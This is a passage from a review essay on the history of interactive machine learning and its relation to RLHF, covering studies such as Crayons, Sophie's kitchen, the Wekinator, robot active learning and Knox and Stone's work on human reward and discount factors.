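# Interactive machine learning and its relation to reinforcement learning from human feedback

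## What interactive machine learning is, and the system that introduced it

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a computer model by giving it some input, seeing at once how its behaviour has changed, and choosing the next input accordingly. Researchers in human-computer interaction have built such systems since the late 1990s, mostly for subject experts with no training in statistics or programming. Some of these researchers later taught robots and simulated agents with praise and criticism, which on its face resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers now use to train language models on people's judgements.

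In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from data rather than following one written by hand. Most early interactive systems trained a classifier, a model that assigns each example to one of a few classes. For example, it might label each pixel in an image as skin or background. A classifier decides using features, which are measurable properties of the example, such as how red a pixel is or how bright its surroundings are.

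In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, receives a number called the reward after each action and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total reward. A discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its nominal value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. A programmer normally writes the function that produces the reward, but a person watching the agent can supply the reward instead.

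### A shorter loop

Specialists usually build a machine learning model with little direct involvement from the people who will use it. They collect the data, choose the features and the learning algorithm, tune the algorithm's settings and measure the result, and very often go back and redo several of these steps. According to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), users are left to supply data, answer questions about the subject and comment on results, and they do all of this through the specialists.

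Amershi and colleagues give the example of a project to group proteins by structure. Machine-learning specialists would compute a clustering, a division of the proteins into groups of similar ones, and take it to a meeting with biochemists. The biochemists would object that two proteins belonged apart, or that some group was too small. The specialists would then adjust the settings to meet the objections and bring a new clustering to the next meeting. Caruana and colleagues, on the machine-learning side, grew frustrated with this process and wrote algorithms that let a person look through many alternative clusterings and add constraints in a single sitting. Amershi and colleagues draw on the project leader's talk at a 2013 workshop and give no timings, so their account doesn't show how much time the change saved.

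They define interactive machine learning by how the model's updates differ from those in the conventional workflow. The updates are rapid, in that the model changes immediately in response to input; focused, in that only a particular aspect of the model changes; and incremental, in that no single update changes it much. A teacher who doesn't know how the algorithm works can therefore steer it by trial and error, because a bad input does little harm and its effect is easy to see. However, an algorithm that must update immediately is often less accurate than a slower one, so the teacher has to compensate with more rounds of input.

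Amershi and colleagues build three propositions on this. First, because the loop is so short, user and system influence each other, which makes it hard to study either alone. Second, research on real users can overturn the assumptions that designers of learning algorithms have made about people. Third, users can take over work that used to belong to specialists, such as tuning parameters or setting constraints, although each new kind of control needs to be tested with the people it is for. The mutual influence between user and system complicates experiments, because a failure may come from the interface, the algorithm, or the way the two fit together.

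Amershi and colleagues limit interactive machine learning to systems whose users consciously interact with a learner in order to improve it. They exclude systems that gather feedback without the user's knowledge, such as a website that rearranges itself according to what visitors click. A single product can do both. A film service is doing interactive machine learning when it asks for a "like" and promptly changes its suggestions, but not when it silently logs what people watch.

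Knox's definition of interactive machine learning requires the human to observe the result of learning before giving further input, and to give that input intentionally, as a teacher. The definition appears in *Interactive Machine Learning*, his slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Annotators who rate a language model's answers for RLHF do so intentionally, but they don't see how each rating changes the model, so their work is not interactive machine learning in Knox's sense.

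Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, write that the interactive loop matters because refining the model draws input out of the user. They concede that training in one batch on everything the user provided could reproduce the finished model's behaviour. They argue that the loop helps most when people cannot say in advance exactly what they want, or when nobody can get the labels beforehand. In the talk abstract *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen adds that a user in a tight loop changes the distribution of the training data. People correct the errors they can see, so the data contain more examples where the learner is weak than a random sample would.

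### Where the term came from

Amershi and colleagues credit Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, of Brigham Young University, with introducing the term to human-computer interaction in 2003. This is a little generous, because Ware, Frank and colleagues had already used it in the title of *Interactive machine learning*, a working paper from the University of Waikato in New Zealand that library catalogues date to March 2000. The journal version (2001) appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, which arguably belongs to the same field. Maulsby and Witten used the phrase even earlier, in *Teaching Agents to Learn* (1997), and Witten later worked with Ware on the Waikato paper. They called their text-editing assistant Cima "an interactive machine learning system", though the phrase there seems to describe the software rather than name a field.

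The practice also predates the name. Webb, Wells and Zheng (1999) had people build expert systems with the help of a learning algorithm, and reported that the combination could improve accuracy and cut development time.

Ware and colleagues also meant something rather different by the term. Their user does the work of the learning algorithm by building a decision tree, a classifier that sorts each example through a series of tests on its features. According to *userClassifier*, Ware's documentation for the software, the program plots the data on two features the user chooses, the user draws a polygon around a cluster of points, and the polygon becomes a test that splits the data in two. The user can also hand any branch over to an automatic method.

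Ware and colleagues found that users, even those who were not experts in the subject, could produce accurate classifiers when a few features were enough for good predictions. When the answer depended on many features in combination, the standard algorithms did better. The journal version adds an artificial example in which an "expert user" beats the automatic methods by a wide margin, but this shows only that such cases can exist.

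In Fails and Olsen's system, by contrast, the person supplies examples and the algorithm builds the tree, which is much closer to what Amershi and colleagues describe. They presented it in two papers in 2003. *Interactive Machine Learning*, from the Intelligent User Interfaces conference, describes the general model of training, viewing and correcting, contrasts it with classical machine learning, and evaluates two algorithms. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, written for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction that April, focuses on the tool, which they named Crayons, and reports a test with users.

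### Painting a classifier

Crayons was for interface designers who wanted to use a camera as an input device, so that a program could respond to a hand or a laser pointer. Once a program has located the hand in the picture, the rest is much like programming for a mouse. The hard part is locating the hand, which requires a pixel classifier. In Fails and Olsen's experience, adjusting a manually built one could take weeks or months.

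The designer starts by collecting pictures that cover the conditions the program will meet, such as different lighting or skin colours. The designer then defines "crayons", one for each class, each with a name and a colour. A hand tracker has two, Skin and Background, plus a transparent one that erases mistakes. The designer paints a few strokes on the first picture and asks for a classifier. Crayons trains one from those strokes, applies it to every pixel, and shows the result as a translucent coloured overlay on the picture, with adjustable opacity. Wherever the overlay is wrong, the designer paints a correction and asks again. When the first picture looks right, the designer moves to the next, and at the end exports the classifier for use in a Java program.

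In the CHI paper's example, the user painted a few strokes on a picture of a hand, which produced a classifier that was roughly right but labelled too much of the hand as background. The user marked the mislabelled areas as skin. The second classifier caught most of the hand but mislabelled some of the background as skin. The user marked those areas as background, and the third classifier was good.

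The learning algorithms of the time didn't suit this way of working, and Fails and Olsen reject four assumptions of classical machine learning. One is that the algorithm will be given a small, fixed set of carefully chosen features. Designers can't choose features, so Crayons computes about 175 for every pixel (the pixel's own colour values, and sums of those values over surrounding squares of several sizes) and the algorithm selects the handful that matter. Another is that training data is scarce, whereas a person can label 100,000 pixels in a session with a paintbrush tool. A third is that training time is unimportant as long as it doesn't run to too many days. Crayons has to produce a new classifier in one to three seconds, because the process stops being interactive if each round takes minutes or hours.

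The remaining assumption of classical machine learning is that a classifier should be judged by how well it extends a limited set of examples to new data. Fails and Olsen instead wanted theirs to reflect quickly what the designer had already shown it, and they relied on the designer to correct it if it went wrong on something new. That is reasonable while the designer is sitting there. But the exported classifier runs on live video that nobody has painted, so its performance on new data matters as much as it does in classical machine learning. Fails and Olsen partly provide for this by letting a designer who notices a failure in use add the misclassified picture and paint on it.

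These demands ruled out several standard methods, including neural networks, which trained far too slowly on the workstations of 2003. Fails and Olsen chose a decision tree. To build one, the algorithm takes each feature F and looks for a threshold T that divides the examples into those with F < T and those with F ≥ T. It scores each split by its impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are within the two groups and is zero when each group contains a single class. It keeps the feature and threshold with the lowest impurity, then repeats the procedure on each group.

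Trying every threshold for 175 features and 100,000 pixels was too slow, so Crayons tries thresholds only in the middle 20 per cent of a feature's values. If that means the middle fifth of the values in sorted order, no split can be more lopsided than 40 to 60, and the tree stays shallow. A perfectly balanced tree over 100,000 examples is about 17 levels deep (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), and if every split were 40 to 60, the deepest branch would have about 23 levels. A shallow tree is also quick to run, which matters for tracking live movement.

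The restriction can make the tree take more steps to isolate a small group of pixels. Suppose the best way to find a laser spot is to pick out the brightest 1 per cent of pixels. A full search finds that threshold in one step, but a search confined to the middle can discard at most 60 per cent of the pixels at a time and needs about five steps. Fails and Olsen accept that the tree learns less well than it might, but argue that designers still reach a good classifier sooner because they can correct it so quickly. The CHI paper reports that results were comparable with those of a full search but gives no figures.

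By the 2014 definition, Crayons is certainly rapid. The user's input is focused, but the system itself is less obviously focused or incremental, since each round generates a new classifier from the painted pixels, and in the hand example a correction in one place caused errors in another.

### Five users and four tasks

To test the tool, Fails and Olsen took four problems they had already solved by conventional programming: tracking skin, paper cards on a table, a robot car on a carpet, and a laser spot. They labelled every pixel of a set of training images by hand. Five people then received brief instruction and trained a classifier for each problem until it matched the hand labels on 98 per cent of pixels.

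| Task | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

All five users were new to the tool, and each finished every task in seven minutes or less. This shows that new users can complete the tasks quickly, but five people are too few for reliable averages, and Fails and Olsen say the numbers are too small for statistical significance.

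The 98 per cent was agreement with labels on the training images, the same pictures the users were painting, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. It may also have been easy to reach for small targets. A picture in Crayons has about 77,000 pixels, and a laser spot twenty pixels across would cover about half of one per cent of them. If the spots were close to that size (the paper doesn't give it), a classifier that labelled the whole picture as background would have passed, which might help to explain how somebody finished in eleven seconds. The skin task is better evidence because the target fills much more of the picture.

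Fails and Olsen estimate the gain over hand programming at three orders of magnitude or more, but nobody was timed programming the four trackers by hand. A thousand times the average time for the skin tracker is about 89 hours, or eleven working days, so the claim holds for that task if hand programming takes weeks, but not if it takes only days, the lower end of their range. The saving would be large even with a generous allowance for error.

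They also noticed that people who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than people who labelled many pixels between rounds. Of all the evidence, this observation bears most directly on whether the loop helps, but it is also the weakest. The users chose their own way of working, the paper gives no separate times for the two styles, and with five people, one or two quick learners could account for the whole difference.

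The Crayons evaluation had no control group, although the closest earlier system, the Visual Apprentice of Jaimes and Chang, offered a natural comparison. It also let people build visual classifiers from their own input, but without interactive feedback from the classifier. Fails and Olsen believe that the rapid feedback reduces the work to minutes. A second group using Crayons with delayed feedback would have tested this.

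## Observing people as they teach a machine

Fails and Olsen timed their users but learned little about what those users were trying to convey. This hardly mattered with Crayons, because a painted stroke can only mean that the pixels under it belong to a certain class. A reward is more ambiguous. Programmers who let a person supply an agent's reward assume that the person is judging what the agent has just done, and by the early 2000s several groups had built robots and game characters on that assumption. In 2006 Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested the assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* by watching 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake.

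### Teaching Sophie to bake

The robot, Sophie, is a character in a video game. Its kitchen holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, which all start on a shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake the cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring an automatic reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start.

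Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every action a in every state s. This number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action there. After each action the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

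The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry among the actions available in the new state. The learning rate α, here 0.3, sets how much of each correction is applied, and the discount factor γ is 0.75. If every entry starts at zero and the teacher gives +1 when the tray goes into the oven, the entry for that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie takes the preceding action, that action's entry rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the teacher does nothing. Sophie picks the action with the highest entry and chooses at random among near ties, so at first it acts mostly at random.

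The teacher gave a reward by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, while Sophie kept acting. The teacher could also click on an object first. According to the instructions, this told Sophie that the message was about that object, but the algorithm ignored the object and treated every reward alike. Thomaz and colleagues included the clicks only to find out what people meant by their rewards. Participants were told that they could send Sophie feedback but could not give it commands.

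Participants trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task it then completed alone. All but one succeeded. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, so they weren't typical novices, though the ratings varied widely. A software error cut short four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people.

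### What people meant by a reward

Many participants used the reward to give guidance about what the learner should do next. If they had been judging past behaviour, their object rewards should have concerned the object Sophie had last used, but for eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards did. Thomaz and colleagues then looked for a case that only guidance could explain. When Sophie is facing the shelf and the bowl on it is empty, there is no achievement to praise, so a positive reward for the bowl must mean something like "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. For well over half of the participants, such rewards made up a substantial share of all the rewards they gave to these two objects.

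In interviews, many people said they had used the clicks to point out the next object, while others had never understood what the clicks were for. The interface probably encouraged pointing, since clicking on a thing is a natural way to point at it. But the algorithm responds the same way whatever prompted the click. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and the teacher rewards the bowl, Q-learning raises the value of putting down the spoon.

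Participants also showed a positive bias. On average, 69.8 per cent of a person's rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first supposed that participants gave more praise as Sophie improved, but most already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly.

They suggest two other explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and felt bad about punishing it. Or people may have tried punishment, seen no reaction, and decided that Sophie was ignoring them. A negative reward lowers an entry in Sophie's table, but the teacher sees nothing change until Sophie is next in the same state and acts differently.

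The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict a surplus of positive rewards and every participant taught the same unresponsive agent through the same slider. An experimenter would have to vary how the agent reacts to punishment, or give people a separate way to encourage it, and compare the results. The bias began early, which counts slightly against the idea that people gave up on punishment, since they would need time to notice that it had no visible effect, though a quarter of a session may well be long enough.

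Participants may also have given more positive rewards because they thought Sophie would learn better from them, as several said in interviews. That belief needn't involve any sympathy for the robot. Some of the surplus may also be guidance, because a teacher who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl gives the bowl a positive reward. The paper doesn't report what share of rewards was positive when guidance is excluded.

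Finally, people changed how they taught as they learned about the learner. Participants gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, until many were rewarding nearly every action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the rate to fall as the novelty faded, as earlier work had suggested. They think people gave more feedback once they realised that it was working. Practice with the mouse could also explain part of the rise, because Sophie doesn't wait for the teacher and a slow teacher misses actions. Several participants described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, which is a fair description of Q-learning. But early rewards help the algorithm more than late ones, so the rise in feedback came at a bad time for it.

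The object rewards are clearer evidence that people adapted their teaching. Many people tried them at first and then stopped, reporting that the rewards "did not seem to be working". They had correctly inferred this from Sophie's behaviour alone.

### Musicians who changed their playing

Sophie's teachers could adapt only by changing their rewards, whereas the musicians observed in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) could also change their own movements and what they wanted the model to do. The researchers' software, the Wekinator, applies the Crayons cycle to gestures. The user makes a gesture in front of a webcam or with a sensor, specifies the matching sound or label, trains a model in a few seconds, and then moves to hear or see what the model does.

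Fiebrink and colleagues met weekly with seven composers for ten weeks, gave 21 students a course assignment, and helped a professional cellist build classifiers for a bow fitted with motion and pressure sensors. The students retrained their models about four times per task. Ten of them reported learning to give clearer examples, such as by tilting the sensor all the way instead of halfway. Twelve changed their choice of gestures, either because the first attempt had failed or because the model did something unexpected that they liked.

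The cellist found that her classifier kept confusing two bouncing bow strokes, spiccato and ricochet. She re-examined her playing and concluded that her spiccato was too close to ricochet. After she corrected it, she could train a better model, and the cello sounded better.

The cellist also caught errors in her own teaching that cross-validation, a standard test, missed. Cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest. Fiebrink and colleagues compared its results with the cellist's ratings of successive models on six tasks. On four of them the correlation was negative, from −0.44 to −0.74, so she tended to prefer the models that scored worse. These correlations come from one person and sometimes from very few versions of a model, so their exact size means little. But even without them, one of her mistakes shows how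 cross-validation can miss a teacher's errors. In an early version she had mislabelled every example of one class. The model learned the wrong labels easily and scored well, because cross-validation treats the teacher's labels as correct, but when she played she discovered that it was useless.

The students' accounts of their own learning are weaker evidence because they come from written answers in a graded assignment, which gave students a reason to report that they had learned something. Musicians are also unusually free to change their goals. A composer can replace one gesture with another that the model handles better and lose nothing, but a doctor training a model to recognise a particular disease has to keep that goal.

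### Teachers with more than one way to teach

Existing algorithms accept rewards and labelled examples. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) studied what feedback people would offer if nothing restricted them. They gave 13 students without computer science backgrounds a pen and a stack of printed emails. The 122 messages came from an employee of the energy company Enron, who had sorted them into four folders. Two learning algorithms had already predicted a folder for each message, correctly in 60 and 75 per cent of cases, and each printout explained the prediction with a rule, keywords or a similar message. The students corrected the predictions and thought aloud about how to improve them.

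Amershi and colleagues count about 500 pieces of feedback, including praise, confusion and other remarks. When Stumpf and colleagues analysed only the criticisms and proposals, they counted 331 suggested changes. More than half of these concerned which words or other features the classifier should use, and 12 per cent concerned how much weight to give them. Other students wanted the classifier to recognise web addresses, to treat a first and last name as a unit, or to file a reply with the message it answered. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the existing algorithms could incorporate 27 per cent of the suggestions without major changes, and another 24 per cent if someone supplied common-sense knowledge about which words belong to which topics.

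Even free-form feedback depends partly on what people are shown. Keyword explanations prompted 69 per cent of the students' requests to adjust weights. The students also made mistakes. When they overruled the classifier, they disagreed with the email's owner about one time in five. The classifier never changed during the session, so the procedure falls outside interactive machine learning as Amershi and colleagues define it. Sophie's teachers dropped object rewards when they saw no effect, and Stumpf's students might also have dropped some of their suggestions if they had seen the effects.

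In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) had a hidden person play a program that responded to its teachers, because no existing program could follow unrestricted teaching. In an earlier study with a real program, teachers had resorted to something like programming as soon as they noticed its limits. Participants in the 2011 study believed they were teaching the control system of a simulated unmanned aircraft to find cargo boats, measure their radiation and write a report. They could demonstrate a procedure, label examples of a concept such as "cargo boat", or give feedback as one to three happy or frowning faces.

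Among the first 12 participants, feedback was the least used of these methods, and 62.5 per cent of it came in the last third of the session, compared with 7.5 per cent in the first. Demonstrations and labelled examples were spread evenly. The same group reported the full study, with 44 participants, in *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011). According to Amershi and colleagues, none of the 44 taught by feedback alone.

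A happy face is a very slow way to teach an aircraft that cargo boats have cargo holds, and participants had quicker ways. Seventeen people taught Sophie by feedback alone because they had no other way to teach. The late timing of feedback may also depend on the task, since a teacher has little to judge when the aircraft hasn't yet been taught what a cargo boat is. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback*, a preliminary study of 58 people teaching a simulated robot arm to reach for things, participants tended to give feedback earlier than demonstrations.

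People also taught in an untidy order. In their workshop slides, *Humans Teaching Robots*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) class only 16 per cent of the 44 teachers as structured, meaning that they labelled objects explicitly, marked where each procedure began and ended, and tested only what they had already taught. Another 34 per cent taught freely, sometimes testing the student on things they had not yet explained. The hidden operator who played the student may have encouraged this, because a human can make sense of a muddled lesson, which gives the teacher little reason to tidy it up.

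### From false assumptions to better learners

A small sample can be enough to refute an assumption. If an algorithm treats every reward as a judgement of the last action, a few people who reward an empty bowl show that it will sometimes misinterpret feedback. It is harder to estimate how often this will happen. The 69.8 per cent comes from 18 people in one simulated kitchen, and another task or a more responsive robot could produce a very different figure.

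These studies also do not show whether a learner that accommodates people will learn better, since none of them compared such a learner with an ordinary one. A natural suggestion can be wrong, or the algorithm can make poor use of it. Some of the same researchers later tested this. Thomaz and Breazeal adapted Sophie to accept guidance, and Amershi and colleagues report that its learning improved significantly. A year after the paper study, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, built an email classifier that accepted changes to its keywords and their weights. For 60 per cent of participants it became more accurate than a version trained only on their choice of folders, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 47 per cent.

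## Experiments that changed the interface or the learning algorithm

### A second mouse button

Many of Sophie's teachers had tried to use rewards as guidance, so Thomaz and Breazeal gave them a separate way to guide it. In the follow-up study, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2006, teachers could use a second mouse button to point to an object. Sophie then chose its next action only from those that involved the object. If Sophie was facing the shelf and the teacher pointed to the bowl, it could pick up the bowl but not the eggs. Rewards worked as before.

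Thomaz and Breazeal compared 11 teachers who had both buttons with 17 who could only give rewards. A trial is one attempt to make the cake, and a failure is a trial that ends in a mistake.

| Average per teacher | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 28.5 | 14.6 | −49% |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | −55% |
| Failures | 18.9 | 11.8 | −38% |

Training took about half as long with guidance, so Sophie failed fewer times in total. Its failure rate was higher, though, at about 3.2 per hundred actions compared with 2.3 without guidance.

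Guidance probably helps because an agent that acts at random takes a long time to do anything worth rewarding. A teacher who can point to the bowl doesn't have to wait for Sophie to pick it up by chance. The second button may also have improved the rewards, since teachers no longer needed to use rewards to point at objects. To separate the two effects, Thomaz and Breazeal would have needed a group whose second button did nothing.

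Thomaz and Breazeal recruited the guidance group later instead of assigning people to groups at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. I would be surprised if those differences halved the training time, but 11 people is a small group. They also report that guidance helped an expert, but this result comes from one user.

### Who chooses the examples

Active learning gives more control to the learner, which chooses what to ask, rather than to the teacher, as guidance does. There is plenty of evidence that active learning reduces the number of labels a model needs, but most of it comes from simulations in which a program answers every question. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) tested it with 24 people and a humanoid robot called Simon.

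Participants taught Simon concepts that described arrangements of two paper shapes. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. With 24 shapes on the table, there were 24 × 23 = 552 possible arrangements. Simon kept track of all the definitions that best fitted the labels so far, and asked about arrangements that matched some of those definitions but not others. When an arrangement matched exactly half of the definitions, either answer ruled out half of them.

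Each participant taught Simon in four modes. Simon asked no questions, asked one after every label, asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped being informative, or asked only when the teacher invited a question. Without questions, only six of the 24 participants taught the concept exactly. All three kinds of questioning improved accuracy and reduced the number of examples Simon needed, and Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference in performance among them.

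Some teachers felt bombarded by the constant questions or felt peripheral. Another found that mode "really easy because I didn't have to think", but that ease has a drawback if the teacher also stops keeping track of what the robot knows. Even so, participants rated constant questions as more enjoyable than none. When they had to choose between the two less insistent modes, two-thirds preferred to decide when Simon could ask.

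The sessions did not get significantly shorter, because people went on teaching after Simon had already learned the concept. When Simon asked no questions, they tended instead to overestimate what it knew. The comparison between teaching with and without questions is also imperfect, because everybody taught the silent robot first and so had more practice by the time it started asking, and because they taught a different concept in each mode.

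An interface can also influence which examples teachers choose without querying them. James Fogarty, Saleema Amershi and others studied this with CueFlik, a system in which people teach a visual concept by labelling images from a search. According to a 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues, users who saw only the best and worst matches trained better models than users who saw the whole collection in ranked order. A varied overview of the images the model classified as matches and non-matches worked better still. In a later experiment, people who could return to earlier versions of their model produced better models in the same amount of time.

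When the learner requests a label, the wording of the request matters too. In 2010, Rosenthal and Dey varied five things: the amount of context, its level of detail, the model's prediction, its uncertainty, and whether the request asked for further feedback. Participants labelled records of their own activities in one study, and strangers' emails and work activities in another. According to the same review, people labelled more accurately when they had enough context and could see the prediction, but information about uncertainty did not help. Although uncertainty is usually the reason for the request, it gives the teacher no information about the email being labelled.

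### Positive circuits

These changes left open how an agent should use the rewards. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) noted that researchers who trained agents on human reward had nearly all chosen lower discount factors (γ) than is usual with a programmed reward, where γ is rarely below 0.9. Sophie's was 0.75, and Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER, used 0. Nobody had explained why low values worked, and Knox and Stone attributed this to positive bias.

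Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each step toward a goal and −0.5 for each step away, and reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect 1. It can also step away, step back, and repeat this forever, which is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.5 this is 0, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.9 it is about 2.1, so the agent does better by never finishing. The two options are equally good at γ ≈ 0.82, and above that the agent circles. Knox and Stone use the term "positive circuit" for a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward.

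A larger reward at the goal can outweigh the loop, but the reward needed grows as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth almost 25, so the teacher would have to reward the last step 25 times as much as any other. At γ = 1 no finite reward is enough. In this example the teacher could remove the incentive to loop by punishing a step away from the goal as heavily as they reward a step toward it, but positive bias makes that less likely.

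The bias also appeared outside Sophie's kitchen. Knox and Stone looked back at 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris teachers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than punishment.

Knox and Stone tested the effect of the discount factor, γ, on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. They took models of the rewards given by 19 of the car's teachers and trained new agents on each model. At γ = 1, the agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99, they did so with 18. Yet with every model, the agents collected more reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, and collecting reward was what the algorithm trained them to do.

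Those teachers had trained agents that acted only on immediate reward, and they might have taught differently if the agents had also taken future reward into account. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which people taught agents that already used the discount factor being tested. They recruited 50 people online to guide a simulated robot through a maze of 30 squares, and kept data from 42. The agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so its behaviour was close to the best possible for the rewards it had received. Any failure could therefore be attributed to the objective rather than to slow learning.

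Success fell steadily as γ rose. Agents were significantly less likely to reach the goal all five times at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 than at γ = 0, though each group had only seven to ten people. Of the 42 teachers, 35 gave rewards that contained at least one positive circuit. Teachers adapted to some extent, and most of those with agents at γ = 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than praise. But half of all the teachers who gave mostly punishment still left a positive circuit in place.

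### A short horizon or an endless task

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. An agent with γ = 0 never circles to collect later praise, because it takes whichever action it expects the teacher to reward most right now. The drawback is that the teacher has to specify the behaviour in every situation, since such an agent can't use a reward at the goal to learn how to get there.

The alternative is to let the task continue, so that the agent can still earn praise after reaching the goal. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), the robot returned to the start whenever it reached the goal, and the agent treated everything as one continuous task. In the example above, an agent that keeps heading for the goal now earns +1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, while circling is still worth only 2.1.

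Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 teachers. The differences between discount factors below 1 largely disappeared, and γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. They then started the successful agents on squares away from the usual route, and 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from every starting square. When they blocked the route near the goal, 9 of those 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 agents at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. A long horizon seems to let an agent learn where the goal is as well as which steps its teacher liked, although the agents at different discount factors may also have explored different parts of the maze.

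The maze is small enough for an agent to keep recalculating the value of every square. In a larger task it would have to concentrate on situations near its current one, so Knox and Stone also tested an agent that did this. It needed a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the original agent. They again attribute this to positive bias. Every square starts with a value of zero, and praise raises the values of squares near the agent while distant ones stay at zero. The agent therefore prefers places it already knows, and may never get close enough to the goal for the teacher to reward it there. Making a task continuous fixes the objective, but an agent that can't work out how best to pursue that objective can still get stuck.

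### Rewards as messages

Positive bias may not be the whole explanation for positive circuits. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was correct, and expect it to infer the behaviour they want. A learner that interprets praise this way has no reason to circle, because hearing "correct" twice is no better than hearing it once. Teachers who expect the learner to maximise reward should take care not to create circuits, so the circuits they do create are evidence that they expect something else.

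In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden and into a house. Each of 24 dogs made a single move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. The researchers also asked whether a dog would accept certain combinations, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, so that they could count a circuit only when the participant's answers implied that a dog would find it worthwhile.

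Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one loop with a positive total reward. Their responses were not biased toward praise, averaging −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. A teacher whose responses balance out over all possible moves can still create such a loop, because it can include only a few of the bad moves. One six-step loop that followed the path and returned through the garden earned an average of +1.20. The result hardly changed when Ho and colleagues replaced the scale with purely physical or purely verbal responses.

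One objection is that no dog moved more than once, so participants could not see one run in circles and correct it. Ho and colleagues then ran experiments with a single dog that improved over time, and later with learners that responded to the feedback, some by maximising it and others by treating it as a message. They report that people were still strongly biased toward using feedback to communicate. This is consistent with the maze experiment, where teachers' feedback became more negative but often not negative enough.

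I find the evidence against reward maximisation stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative. When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by how they responded, 15 praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as predicted. Another 16 praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking the wrong way. Neither hypothesis had predicted this, and a learner that treated all praise as meaning "that was the correct move" would misinterpret these teachers' feedback too.

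People seem to treat punishment of other people in a similar way. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval.

### When quick corrections mislead

A teacher can also misunderstand the learner, and the quick feedback that makes interactive machine learning attractive can make this worse. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Participants could choose which words the classifier should use, the kind of control that Stumpf's students had most often wanted.

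Wu and colleagues trained each classifier on 400 reviews and showed the participant 56 of its most informative words, one at a time. For each word, the participant saw examples of its use and the classifier's scores with and without it. If the participant rejected the word, the classifier was retrained before the next word appeared. The scores came from a separate set of 100 reviews, and Wu and colleagues kept another 2,500 for a final test that participants never saw.

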